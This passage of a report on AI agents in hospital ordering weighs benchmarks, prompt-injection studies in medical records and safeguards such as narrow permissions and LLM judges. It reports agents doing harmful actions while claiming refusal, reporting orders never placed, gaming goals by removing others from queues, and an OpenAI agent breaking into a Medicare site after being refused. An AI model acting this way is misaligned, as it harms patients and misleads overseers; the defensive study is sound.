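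A physician's signature protects the patient only if the physician reads the draft order critically. After signing a few hundred correct drafts, a busy physician may well start signing them as automatically as other physicians dismiss warnings.

### Acting without approval

The agents that act alone mostly handle communication. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI agents, explained*, Epic's director of AI describes one that finds patients with overdue vaccinations and can message them itself. At Advocate, agents handle parts of infusion scheduling and message patients before treatment. A wrong message could delay an infusion, but it does not administer a drug, and patients can question it.

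Utah has gone further, though outside hospitals. In January 2026 it began a trial with the company Doctronic, whose AI renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which the software could renew prescriptions in that class without a physician's approval. Renewals are among the safest orders to automate because a physician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. The main danger is a change since the drug was last prescribed, such as a pregnancy, a new drug or failing kidneys.

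None of these products directly controls an infusion pump, a dispensing cabinet or a surgical robot. An agent that can place orders could still affect a pump or cabinet, because both work from the patient's orders.

### How many hospitals use agents?

*Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health-care officials responsible for security or AI strategy. In the survey, 28% of organisations used agents regularly and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey's sponsor, Imprivata, sells security software that controls access to hospital systems and would benefit if hospitals were worried about agents.

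In the survey, 72% of respondents said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department. "AI tools" could include a chatbot that a physician pastes notes into, so the figure does not show that unapproved agents are placing orders. But an unapproved tool can do harm even without access to patient records. In 2024 a transcription agent joined a meeting of physicians in Ontario through an old calendar invitation, recorded their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

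Epic gives a higher figure, saying that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). That counts any AI feature, including simple summaries. But Epic has 43.7% of the American market for acute-care hospital records, so the permissions it gives agents by default will affect many patients.

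### Connections to outside software

Landi (2026), in *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, reports that since October Epic's agents have been able to retrieve information and carry out tasks in other companies' applications. Agents that hospitals build themselves with Epic's Agent Factory can do the same. Agent Factory requires no programming, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027.

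Epic plans to open connections in the other direction in 2027, so that outside agents can work inside its software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI programs to data and tools. An Epic executive announced this on November 18 but did not give a month or say which functions outside agents could use, according to Deans (2026), in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*. The choice of functions matters far more to patients than the connection itself, because an agent that can sign orders would be a new kind of prescriber, while one that can only search the chart would be much like OpenAI's current link.

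Brendan Keeler, a consultant on the same panel, pointed out that MCP would be limited by the functions a record system makes available. He added that software can sometimes do more by operating the ordinary screens, as a person would. If an agent uses a physician's login and clicks through the order screen, the record system may treat its actions as the physician's, even if the hospital has blocked agents from placing orders through FHIR.

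### From an agent's request to the pump

Suppose a hospital lets an agent adjust heparin for the 70 kg patient in the earlier examples. The agent first uses FHIR to retrieve the patient's recent blood results, with the time of each sample. It then submits a MedicationRequest, the FHIR form for a drug order, which lists the patient, drug, dose and frequency.

In the form's status field, "draft" marks a request as a proposal and "active" marks it as an order to carry out. That one word can therefore determine whether the agent is drafting an order or acting alone. A hospital that wants only drafts should set up its record system to refuse active requests from the agent, because the agent might not follow an instruction to submit only drafts.

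Once it is active, the request takes the same path as a physician's order.

| Step | If the agent only drafts | If the agent can place orders |
|---|---|---|
| Read the results and choose a dose | Agent | Agent |
| Sign the order | Physician | Nobody |
| Review the order | Pharmacist, or nobody with autoverification | Pharmacist, or nobody with autoverification |
| Take the drug from the cabinet | Nurse | Nurse |
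| Start or change the infusion | Nurse | Nurse |

The pharmacist and nurse who still handle the order may find it hard to catch a plausible mistake. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample from a 70-kilogram patient at 10:30, and at 11:00 the physician lowers the heparin from 18 to 15 units per kilogram per hour. The result arrives at noon and shows that the blood is clotting too slowly. If the agent overlooks that the sample was taken before the change, it may lower the rate again, to 12. The patient then receives 840 units an hour instead of 1,050 and may develop a clot. Dose limits would not stop the order, because 12 is an ordinary dose. To catch the mistake, the pharmacist would have to compare the time of the sample with the time of the last change. If the pump is linked to the record, the nurse would see 12 already filled in.

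An agent could also send a valid order to the wrong patient's chart. Epic's *Want to interoperate?* warns developers to take extra care that anything they write into the record is accurate and entered for the correct patient. A barcode scan would not catch this mistake, because the wristband, the bag and the order would all match.

### PhysicianBench

There is little evidence on how well AI agents write orders in real hospitals. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most relied on public benchmarks, simulations, old data or small panels of experts.

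MedAgentBench, an early benchmark for agents that work in patient records, has 300 tasks built from ten templates. Most take a single step, such as looking up a laboratory value or placing one order. When Stanford researchers published it in 2025, the best model completed about 70% of the tasks.

In May 2026, another Stanford team published a much harder test, *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026). Its 100 tasks are based on real cases in which a primary care physician sent a written question to a specialist, who would read the whole record and recommend tests or treatment. The tasks cover 21 specialties and use real patients' records, which the team altered to protect privacy. Physicians reviewed every task.

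The agent receives a request and 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create drug orders, orders for tests and referrals, appointments, and messages in it, and one saves documents. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. Each attempt runs on a fresh copy of the record, so mistakes cannot carry over to the next attempt.

The tasks have 670 checkpoints, about seven per task, and an agent must pass all of a task's checkpoints to complete it. To check an order, a program searches the record afterwards for one with the right drug, dose and frequency, so an agent gets no credit for just writing that it has placed the order. Language models grade much of the reasoning and documentation.

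| Model | Completed on one try | At least one success in three tries (estimate) | Completed on all three tries | Average tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 57.4% | 28% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 18% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 37.9% | 18% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 37.7% | 13% | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 27.9% | 6% | 35.3 |

The first four did best of the 12 models tested, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was the best open-source model. GPT-5.5 completed 41% of the 26 prescribing tasks.

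The scores are already out of date. GPT-5.5 came out only a month after GPT-5.4 and scored almost 19 points higher, and companies have released much stronger models since, so current agents would probably do considerably better. But Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than its predecessor and searched the records less, so a hospital has to test an agent again whenever the model behind it changes.

The scoring is also strict, because missing one checkpoint fails the whole task. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of the tasks. Many physicians might fail too, but the benchmark has no scores for physicians working under the same rules. The results show that GPT-5.5 often left something out or got something wrong, but not that it was worse than a typical physician.

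### Incomplete plans and missing orders

Clinical reasoning accounted for 42.5% of the checkpoints that GPT-5.5 failed, documentation for 28.1%, placing orders and other actions for 19.4%, and finding data for 10%. For most other models, reasoning accounted for about half of the failed checkpoints. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the two models rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often, they had the right general idea but left out a specific detail, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

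When an action failed, the agent had usually described it correctly in its note but never created the order. In a hospital, the next physician might read that the patient had a referral and assume that somebody was arranging it. A physician who leaves a task undone usually leaves the note undone too, but these agents can write a complete, well-written plan that nobody is carrying out. Software can detect this error fairly easily by comparing the note with the orders.

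A more dangerous failure by Claude Opus 4.6 involved a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because they don't get the normal signal from the pituitary. She had written that she was tired and that her blood pressure was unstable. The agent searched her record thoroughly but wrongly concluded from one high hormone level that the glands themselves had failed. It recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces a hormone her body was still making. The drug can raise blood pressure and lower potassium, and she already had high blood pressure. The agent also called for an urgent cardiology referral but did not order one.

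A dose limit would not have caught this error, because the drug itself was wrong. A pharmacist might have questioned giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient with high blood pressure, but the agent's note would have contained a confident explanation for it.

### Why repeated success matters

A benchmark can give an agent three tries, but a patient's order should be right the first time. GPT-5.5's average of 46.3% hides large differences between tasks. If it had had the same 46.3% chance on every task, it would have completed only about 10 of the 100 on all three tries:

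0.463 × 0.463 × 0.463 ≈ 0.10

It actually completed 28. Working back from the published scores, it appears to have completed 28 tasks three times, 21 twice, 13 once and 38 never. (By that count, it completed 62 at least once, so the published estimate of 57.4% looks a little low.)

The 34 tasks with mixed results are the most worrying for a hospital. If an agent always fails at a certain kind of task, staff will find out during testing and can avoid using the agent for it. An agent that succeeds only some of the time may pass the test and then fail with a patient. Even three successes in a row prove little, because an agent that is right 80% of the time will achieve that about half the time.

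Small error rates also add up. Suppose each patient needs 40 drug orders during a hospital stay (an invented figure) and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of patients would have at least one wrong order. If the agent got each order right 99.9% of the time, about 4% of patients would.

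### The case for using agents

The same arithmetic applies to people. The EQUIP study, which Britain's General Medical Council published in 2009, found errors in 8.9% of about 124,000 drug orders at 19 English hospitals. Many of the errors were minor, and most never reached the patient because pharmacists caught them during normal checks. The figure is old and comes partly from paper charts, but it shows that a hospital should not require an agent to be perfect.

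A drafting agent could improve on that figure even if physicians checked its work badly. If 2% of its drafts contained an error and physicians missed half of those errors, 1% of orders would reach the pharmacist with an error, far fewer than in the English hospitals. The 2% is hypothetical, and PhysicianBench is a poor basis for estimating the real rate because its tasks are much harder than a routine order. The comparison also depends on how serious the errors are, since ten missing stop dates may matter less than one wrong drug.

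Agents can also reduce clerical work. Oracle says its agent has saved physicians more than 400,000 hours of documentation in almost two years, Pennic reports. Oracle also says that clinicians at one customer, Southwest General, spent 18.6% less time in the record per patient and did 14.15% less work after hours after adopting the note-writing tool. These vendor figures are for drafting notes. Drafted orders will save less time if physicians read them as carefully as they should. At ECU Health, one summarising agent saves about 20 hours a week, roughly half of one employee's working time.

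I think the case for agents is strongest where nobody is doing the work now. Patients miss appointments, test results go unread, and few hospitals have enough staff to call everyone. In Epic's *Newsweek Explores Agentic AI in Healthcare*, the company's chief medical officer, Jackie Gerhart, wished for "thousands of doctors" to make such calls. In an Epic survey reported by Fierce Healthcare, 68% of users said that summaries including notes from other organisations had shown them information they would otherwise have missed. An agent that finds an abnormal result nobody has followed up may prevent serious harm even if it misses others. It can act on the result without permission to order drugs, by alerting a nurse or offering the patient an appointment.

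## How an AI agent can be misled or exceed its task

An AI agent that can place orders can be misused without a stolen password. It may follow an instruction hidden in a patient's chart or act on a false reading from a monitor. It may also have correct information but carry out its task in a way nobody wanted. The hospital's login checks usually offer no protection, because the agent is using permissions the hospital gave it.

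### Why a model can mistake a letter for a command

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a clerk types a patient's name into a well-built form, the database stores the text as a name, whatever the words are. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the hospital's instructions, the physician's request and the contents of the chart as one sequence of text and generates a continuation. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give priority to the hospital and the user, which makes it likely to do so but does not guarantee it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* explains that prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting the model to treat data as instructions.

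Medical records make the problem harder because they are full of legitimate instructions. A cardiologist's letter may ask the family doctor to stop a blood thinner before an operation, and a useful agent should notice that request. The agent therefore can't ignore every instruction in the chart, and has to judge whether the writer was entitled to make the request and whether it suits the patient.

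Many people without an account can get text into a record. Patients send messages, other clinics send referral notes, and staff scan letters that software converts into searchable text. Clinicians also copy old notes into new ones, so a planted instruction can outlast the document it came in. The person who files the letter may not be able to see the instruction. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* lists images, metadata and zero-width characters among the places it can be hidden. Fan and colleagues report that instructions hidden in medical images misled several leading models in cancer-related tasks.

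### How often the attacks work

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, in simulated conversations with patients. Text added to the patient's messages steered the models towards unsuitable treatments, sometimes by citing invented research. The models gave the unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations with the added text, compared with 4 of 108 without it.

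The researchers then tested three larger models on a single case, in which a pregnant woman had nausea and the added text promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four of five. However, the attacker in this experiment had unusual control, because malicious code in the browser altered the patient's own words before they reached the model. A sentence in one scanned letter among hundreds of documents would probably have less influence.

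In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated medical software and hid harmful goals in the records and tool outputs that the agents read. The attacks succeeded 46.9% of the time against an agent running on GPT-5.2 and 36.9% against one on GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 agent also completed 86.1% of ordinary medical tasks, compared with 66.4% for the GPT-5.2 agent, so usefulness improved more than resistance to attack. Stronger models released since then may resist attacks better. The researchers had also refined their attacks in advance against a substitute agent, so the rates apply to skilled attackers rather than typical ones.

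Success rates varied widely with the attacker's goal. Hidden text got the GPT-5.4 agent to choose an unnecessarily expensive drug in 86.2% of attempts, while attempts to extract private data mostly failed. In another test, the user openly told the agents to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic. They complied about 47% of the time on average, but none disclosed unneeded personal information when asked directly. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training covers privacy much better than allergies. This weakness matters even without an attacker, because a physician who has forgotten an allergy could give the same instruction.

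Agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits also often carried out a harmful action and then replied with a refusal to do it. If the action were a drug order, a physician who read the refusal would reasonably assume that no order had been placed, while the pharmacy was already preparing the drug.

### Several agents reading the same note

One proposed safeguard is to have several agents discuss each case, as specialists might, so that the others can outvote one that has been misled. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, on medical exam questions. They added to each question one passage arguing for a wrong answer, using eight styles of attack. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that changed to the attacker's answer.

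| System and model | No defence | PromptArmor, the best existing defence on average | Sakib and colleagues' defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7 | 14.3 | 4.1 |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8 | 15.0 | 3.7 |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Single model, Llama | 52.2 | 17.7 | 5.6 |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9 | 23.9 | 7.4 |

Discussion among the agents helped a little with one model and made results worse with the other. They all read the same planted passage, so they tended to make the same mistake, much as several checks in the 2013 overdose relied on one wrong entry.

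Older defences mostly look for text that gives the model an order. They worked well against blunt commands but poorly against a note that attributed the wrong answer to a team of specialists. Even with the most effective defence against it, the note changed MDAgents' answer in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Because such a note looks like ordinary clinical writing, a filter that removed everything like it would also remove real specialists' advice.

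When the researchers asked a model to compare a passage that had misled it with the patient's findings, the model rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of cases. Their defence uses this ability. One model sorts the sentences of the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgments, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgment supports the system's decision, another model checks every judgment against the findings alone. The defence deletes the judgments that fail, and the system decides again.

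The results are good, but they come mainly from multiple-choice questions. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of medical prompt injection that includes unsafe advice planted in retrieved documents, had the systems write recommendations in their own words. The defence reduced harmful answers on that benchmark from 27–33% to 12–20%, which is still far too many for an agent that places orders. The defence also relies on the findings being true.

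### A patient monitor that could have shown false readings

In January 2025 CISA and the FDA warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. When connected to the internet, it sent patients' data to a fixed outside address, which CISA traced to a university. It could also download files from that address and overwrite its own software with them. A separate flaw could let an intruder run commands on the monitor remotely. An attacker might have used these weaknesses to make the monitor malfunction or show false readings. The FDA knew of no injury or attack. It advised hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and to stop using any they needed for remote monitoring.

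CISA called the function a back door. It argued that this was not a normal way to update software, because the monitor did not check the files or track versions, and the hospital could not know what was running on it. The security company Claroty examined the monitor and concluded that poor design was more likely. The manuals listed the same address, with instructions to assign it to the hospital's central monitoring station, inside the hospital's own network. If a hospital had set up its network differently, the monitor would try to reach that address on the internet instead.

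Claroty's explanation seems more convincing, since a spy would probably not publish the address in the manual. But the risk to the patient is much the same whatever the maker intended, because anyone who controlled that address, or could impersonate it on the network, might have changed the monitor's software.

An agent that adjusts drugs according to such a monitor could do harm even if nobody has planted instructions in the text it reads. Suppose it controls norepinephrine, a drug that raises blood pressure, and aims for an average pressure of 65 (the figures here are invented). The patient's true pressure is 75, but the monitor shows 55. If the monitor always reads 20 too low, the agent raises the dose until the monitor shows 65, and the true pressure settles at 85. If the monitor is stuck at 55, the reading doesn't change as the dose rises, so the agent may keep raising the dose until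 it reaches a hard limit or somebody intervenes.

A nurse would see the same wrong number, but could notice that the patient looked well and measure the pressure with another cuff. The agent would also need a reading from a separate device, because two readings from one compromised monitor can agree and still be wrong. A simpler protection is to let the agent raise the dose only once or twice before a nurse has to confirm the pressure by hand.

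### Agents that did more than anyone asked

The transcription agent that emailed patients' details after the physicians' meeting in Ontario had not been misled by a planted instruction or a false reading. Bettelheim, who attributes the account to the Ontario authorities, identifies the agent as a product of the company Otter. It had a valid recurring invitation and did what such products are meant to do, which is transcribe meetings and circulate summaries. This caused harm because the meeting was confidential and the invitation list was outdated.

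An agent with similar access to surgeons' calendars could send the next day's operating list, with patients' names and diagnoses, to everyone who had ever received an invitation. If it could also edit the calendars, it might move operations on behalf of a surgeon who had left, much as expired accounts could still open some Pyxis cabinets. A nurse working from an emailed copy of the pharmacy's queue might prepare a dose that the physician had since cancelled.

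A second case involved an AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises the public on cybersecurity, describes a news report that the assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The user had asked for a booking but had not explicitly approved removing anyone else. ASD calls this specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that conflicts with what the person meant.

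Operating lists and drug queues are like the gym's waiting list in that moving one patient up usually moves someone else down. An agent told to find Mrs A the earliest possible date for a hip replacement could succeed by removing Mr B, who would get no error message and might wait months before asking what had happened. In the pharmacy, an agent trying to get its patient's antibiotic sooner could mark the order as urgent. If the agent on every ward did this, the label would no longer distinguish urgent orders from routine ones. A patient with sepsis would then wait behind patients with minor infections, and staff can't reverse a delay in treatment the way they can restore a deleted booking.

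In a more serious case in 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Albanese dated the breach to July 18, but documents later released in parliament put it on June 19, Australian time.

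Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. It then found a flaw in the Medicare site that let it run commands without a password. It read internal program files and settings and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. It had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency on September 10, 83 days after the breach.

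Unlike the other agents, this one had no permission to be where it was. It treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. A hospital agent looking for a missing test result may also be refused, on a network where old devices have fixed passwords and some accept commands from anyone.

### Permissions narrow enough to limit the damage

Hospitals can't rely on an agent to recognise every trick or unwanted shortcut, but they can limit what it is able to do when it fails. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means that each user or program gets only the access its task requires. The record system has to enforce these limits itself, as with the rule that an agent may only draft orders.

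For an agent that adjusts heparin, the difference might look like this.

| | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Every chart in the hospital | Patients on heparin on one ward |
| Orders | Any drug | Changes to an existing heparin order, up to 10% each |
| Messages | Any address | The patient's own nurse and physician |
| Network | The internet and other hospital systems | The record system only |
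| Duration | Until somebody cancels it | One shift |

One planted sentence could lead an agent with broad access to order an opioid for a stranger or email charts to an outsider. The record system would block both actions if the agent's access were narrow. The limits also have to cover totals, because three small increases of 10% would take 18 units per kilogram per hour to almost 24. The time limit resembles a suggestion by Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and executive at the security company Imprivata. Bettelheim reports that Kelly wants credentials that let an agent do one task for a set period.

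Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, measured the benefit of limiting agents' tools and data in an application that writes medical reports. The original version gave a single agent every tool. The redesigned version divided the work among agents that each had only the tools and data they needed. Kearns attacked both versions with five mostly small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks that aimed to do something outside the report, such as disclosing data or misusing a tool, succeeded 21.7% of the time against the original version and 2.5% against the redesigned one.

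Attacks that changed the diagnosis in the report were much harder to stop, and made up 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded. Their success rate, calculated from the published figures, appears to have fallen from about 59% to about 40%. Writing a diagnosis was the agent's job, so restricting its tools could not prevent it from writing the wrong one. Similarly, the heparin agent with narrow access could still choose a wrong heparin dose.

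### Do useful agents need broad access?

The main objection to narrow permissions is that they would make agents less useful and sometimes less safe. A good drug order may depend on a kidney test from last week, an allergy noted at another hospital and a remark in a nurse's note. The agents in *PhysicianBench* often failed because they left out details, and an agent that could not open half the chart would leave out more. Someone also has to define and update each agent's permissions, and a hospital with hundreds of agents may grant them all wide access instead.

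The objection is strong for read access but much weaker for write access. An agent may need the whole chart to choose a heparin dose, but it doesn't need permission to order morphine, edit allergies or send email. Similarly, a pharmacist needs to know when surgery is planned, but few hospitals would let a new pharmacist change the operating list for that reason. Kearns's redesign also raised the accuracy of the reports from 72.5% to 86.5%. The redesign changed several things at once, so narrower access may not have caused the improvement, but it evidently did not ruin the application.

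The agent that reads the most outside text is also the most exposed to planted instructions. Hospitals can reduce this risk by dividing the work between agents. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, recommends that one component propose a plan and another carry it out under stricter permissions. The agent that reads letters and messages could have no write access, and could pass on only a number and the name of a drug from a fixed list. The number could still be wrong, but it couldn't contain an instruction to do something else. If the first agent passes on free text instead, that text can include a planted instruction, and two agents with narrow permissions may together do what neither could do alone.

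Permissions give less protection against an agent like the one in Australia, which exploited a flaw in the other system. A hospital that runs capable agents therefore has to block their network access to the pumps, cabinets and servers they don't need, and have a person review any refused request. An agent that keeps trying after a refusal should lose its access until somebody knows why.

Restrictions are hardest to apply in emergencies, which is why dispensing cabinets have an override function. Agents need such an exception less than nurses do. If a patient is bleeding and the heparin agent isn't permitted to act, it can alert the nurse, who can stop the pump. The delay could matter on a ward at night with one nurse for many patients. That is a reason to let the agent pause heparin by itself but require a person to approve any increase, although a long pause can also cause a clot.

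## Checking an agent's orders before they reach a patient

Narrow permissions cannot stop an agent from choosing a wrong dose, so a person or a program has to check the order itself. If a physician checks every order thoroughly, the agent saves little time. Developers therefore often use a second language model, called a judge, to assess whether the agent's actions were correct and safe.

### Planting errors in correct runs

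It is hard to measure how well a judge performs on real orders, because someone first has to know which orders are wrong. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, avoided this problem by planting the errors. Two AI agents attempted tasks from MedAgentBench, the benchmark of short tasks in simulated patient records. Each attempt produced a run, a full record of what the agent looked up, ordered and answered. Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter set of rules, and scripted correct runs where the agents had produced none, for a total of 193. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these correct runs, each with one clinical error.

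For example, a correct run might look up a patient's magnesium level, find it low and order a replacement. A faulty copy of the run omits the lookup but keeps the same order and final answer.

| Inserted error | What changed in the copy | Faulty runs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The agent reads or writes in another patient's record | 60 |
| Wrong dose | The dose is ten times too high or too low | 18 |
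| Wrong unit | The number stays the same but the unit changes | 60 |
| Ignored result | The agent orders a treatment the blood result rules out, or omits one it calls for | 60 |
| Skipped check | The agent places the order without looking up the blood result first | 38 |
| Misreported value | The agent's reasoning or answer contradicts the record | 60 |
| False completion | The agent reports an order that it never placed | 60 |
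| Wrong code | The order names a different test, drug or referral | 60 |

Six judges then assessed the originals and the copies separately. All six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The share of faulty runs that a judge flags is a misleading score, since a judge that flags everything gets 100%. Ghafouri instead used paired discrimination, which compares each faulty copy with its own original:

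paired discrimination = (pairs with only the faulty copy flagged − pairs with only the original flagged) ÷ all pairs

If there are 60 pairs, a judge that flags only the faulty copy in 45 of them and only the original in 3 scores (45 − 3) ÷ 60, or 0.70. A judge that flags all 120 runs scores zero.

The measure comes from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), which tested a judge on a simulated customer-support desk. The judge was given only the customer's request and the final reply, so it had no way of detecting errors that left the reply unchanged. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of such errors in four categories.

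### What a judge has to see

Ghafouri's judges did no better when they saw only the task and the agent's final answer. On errors that left the answer unchanged, their paired discrimination was −0.01, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs.

Showing the judges the agent's actions helped, but they still flagged about 40% of correct runs. The biggest improvement came from also showing them what the patient record had returned to the agent, such as a blood result. A judge needs the magnesium level, for example, to tell whether an order for magnesium was right. Adding this information raised paired discrimination by 0.39 and cut false alarms to 7%.

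Seeing the agent's reasoning did not help the judges overall, and it made them worse at detecting misreported values, by 0.18, perhaps because a confident explanation persuaded them. When the judges could see everything, their average score was 0.75.

Misreported values were the hardest errors to catch. Ghafouri read 40 of the judges' explanations for passing a run as safe. In nine of them, the judge noted that the reported value contradicted the record but did not treat this as a reason to flag the run. A hospital could probably prevent some of these misses by telling the judge to flag any contradiction, though changes to the instructions made little difference elsewhere in the study.

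MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges, including the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size, caught all nine. The best single judge scored 0.81, and combining all six raised the score only to about 0.85 because they tended to miss the same errors.

### Adding fixed rules

The benchmark's grader caught 91% of the planted errors, but it passed all 38 runs with a skipped blood test. It checks orders and answers against a reference, and both were correct in those runs. An agent that orders magnesium without looking up the patient's level will sometimes be right by luck. A hospital that chose an agent by its benchmark score could not tell that agent from one that looks up the level first.

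Ghafouri's rule-based checker also checks the agent's steps. Its rules cover whether the agent opened the right patient's record, looked up the required result before ordering, calculated the dose correctly and actually placed the orders it reported. The checker caught 71% of the errors, compared with 87% for a majority of the judges, but it missed different ones. It found every skipped blood test and every false completion, but none of the wrong codes and only 30% of the wrong units. A majority of the judges caught all the wrong codes and units.

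Together, the two methods caught 97% of the errors without using the benchmark's reference answers. For every type of error except misreported values, one method or the other caught every case, so the remaining 3% must all have been misreported values, about a fifth of the 60 in the study.

The 97% probably overstates what a hospital could expect. The tasks were short and took place in one simulated record system, which acknowledged orders without saving them. Each faulty run had only one error. Of the 34 correct runs with drug orders, 32 came from scripts rather than from an agent. Ghafouri assigned the levels of potential harm by rule, without review by clinicians, and only 12 errors were in the highest level. The checker needed rules for only ten categories of task, whereas a hospital would need rules for thousands of drugs and tests. On the other hand, the judges were fairly small models,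 and the best commercial ones might do better.

### Eight false alarms for every real error

When errors are rare, most warnings from even a good judge are false alarms, as with the attack detector for surgical robots. Suppose agents place 10,000 orders, 1% of them faulty, and a judge catches 88% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. These rates are close to those in Ghafouri's study. The judge would flag 88 faulty orders and 693 correct ones.

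| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty orders | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Correct orders | 693 | 9,207 | 9,900 |
| All orders | 781 | 9,219 | 10,000 |

Only 88 of the 781 warnings, or 11%, point to a faulty order. At two minutes each, a pharmacist would need 26 hours to read them all. Clinicians override about 80% of drug-interaction warnings. If pharmacists dismissed the judge's warnings at that rate, regardless of merit, they would stop about 18 of the 100 faulty orders. The 12 faulty orders that the judge passed might also get less scrutiny than they would have without it.

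As agents make fewer errors, a larger share of the judge's warnings are false alarms. If only 0.1% of orders were faulty, the judge would flag about 9 faulty orders and 699 correct ones, so roughly one warning in 80 would be real. Patients would be much safer overall, but the people reading the warnings would have even less reason to take them seriously.

Ghafouri calculates that a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be real if 1% of orders were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. But a hospital may be better served by a judge that catches fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms. The judge that caught the most errors, gpt-oss 120B, found 96% of them but wrongly flagged 14% of correct runs. If 100 of 10,000 orders were faulty, it would give about 1,480 warnings, 96 of them real. The smaller gpt-oss 20B caught only 71% of errors but wrongly flagged 1% of correct runs, so it would give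 170 warnings, 71 of them real. I expect a busy pharmacy would stop more faulty orders with the smaller model, because staff are more likely to read 170 warnings than 1,480.

### When the record itself is misleading

A hospital can also send warnings back to the agent instead of to a person. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues tested this at the Charité hospital in Berlin with six current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol (*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, 2026). The agents did paperwork for invented radiology patients, such as recording whether anyone had told the ward about an urgent finding. The safeguards checked each entry just before the agent wrote it to the record. If the safeguards blocked an entry, the agent received the reason and could revise the entry twice.

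| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Basic permissions and system checks | 19.4% |
| Plus 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Plus an AI checker | 13.2% |

The two safeguards together prevented about a third of the serious errors. The improvement from the rules alone could have been due to chance. About two-thirds of the blocks were unnecessary, but the agents completed no fewer tasks correctly because they could revise and continue. This is an advantage over sending every warning to a pharmacist. But revision did not always fix the problem, as the agent sometimes deleted only the phrase that had triggered the rule and resubmitted the rest of the misleading entry.

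This result looks much worse than Ghafouri's 97%, partly because it counts the errors left after revision rather than the planted errors detected. The errors also differed. Ghafouri's planted errors contradicted the record, so a judge could find them by reading it. In about half of Eminovic and colleagues' cases, a document in the record was itself misleading, such as a letter from another hospital that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The agents usually opened that document, and more than half of their wrong statements cited it. With both safeguards, 17.4% of these cases still ended in a serious error.

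The AI checker read the same documents as the agent. The researchers tried a much larger model as the checker for two of the agents, and it did not reduce errors further. When two documents conflict about which lung has collapsed, somebody has to look at the scan or call the ward. The safeguard should therefore detect the conflict and make the agent ask, as Eminovic and colleagues also recommend.

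These were documentation tasks, so the percentages don't carry over to drug orders. But an agent that orders drugs also relies on referral letters and old notes.

### Dose rules, signatures and delays

Hospitals have other safeguards, most of them older than AI agents. They differ in which errors they catch and whether they catch them while staff can still undo the order.

| Safeguard | Mainly catches | Mainly misses | Can staff undo a wrong order? |
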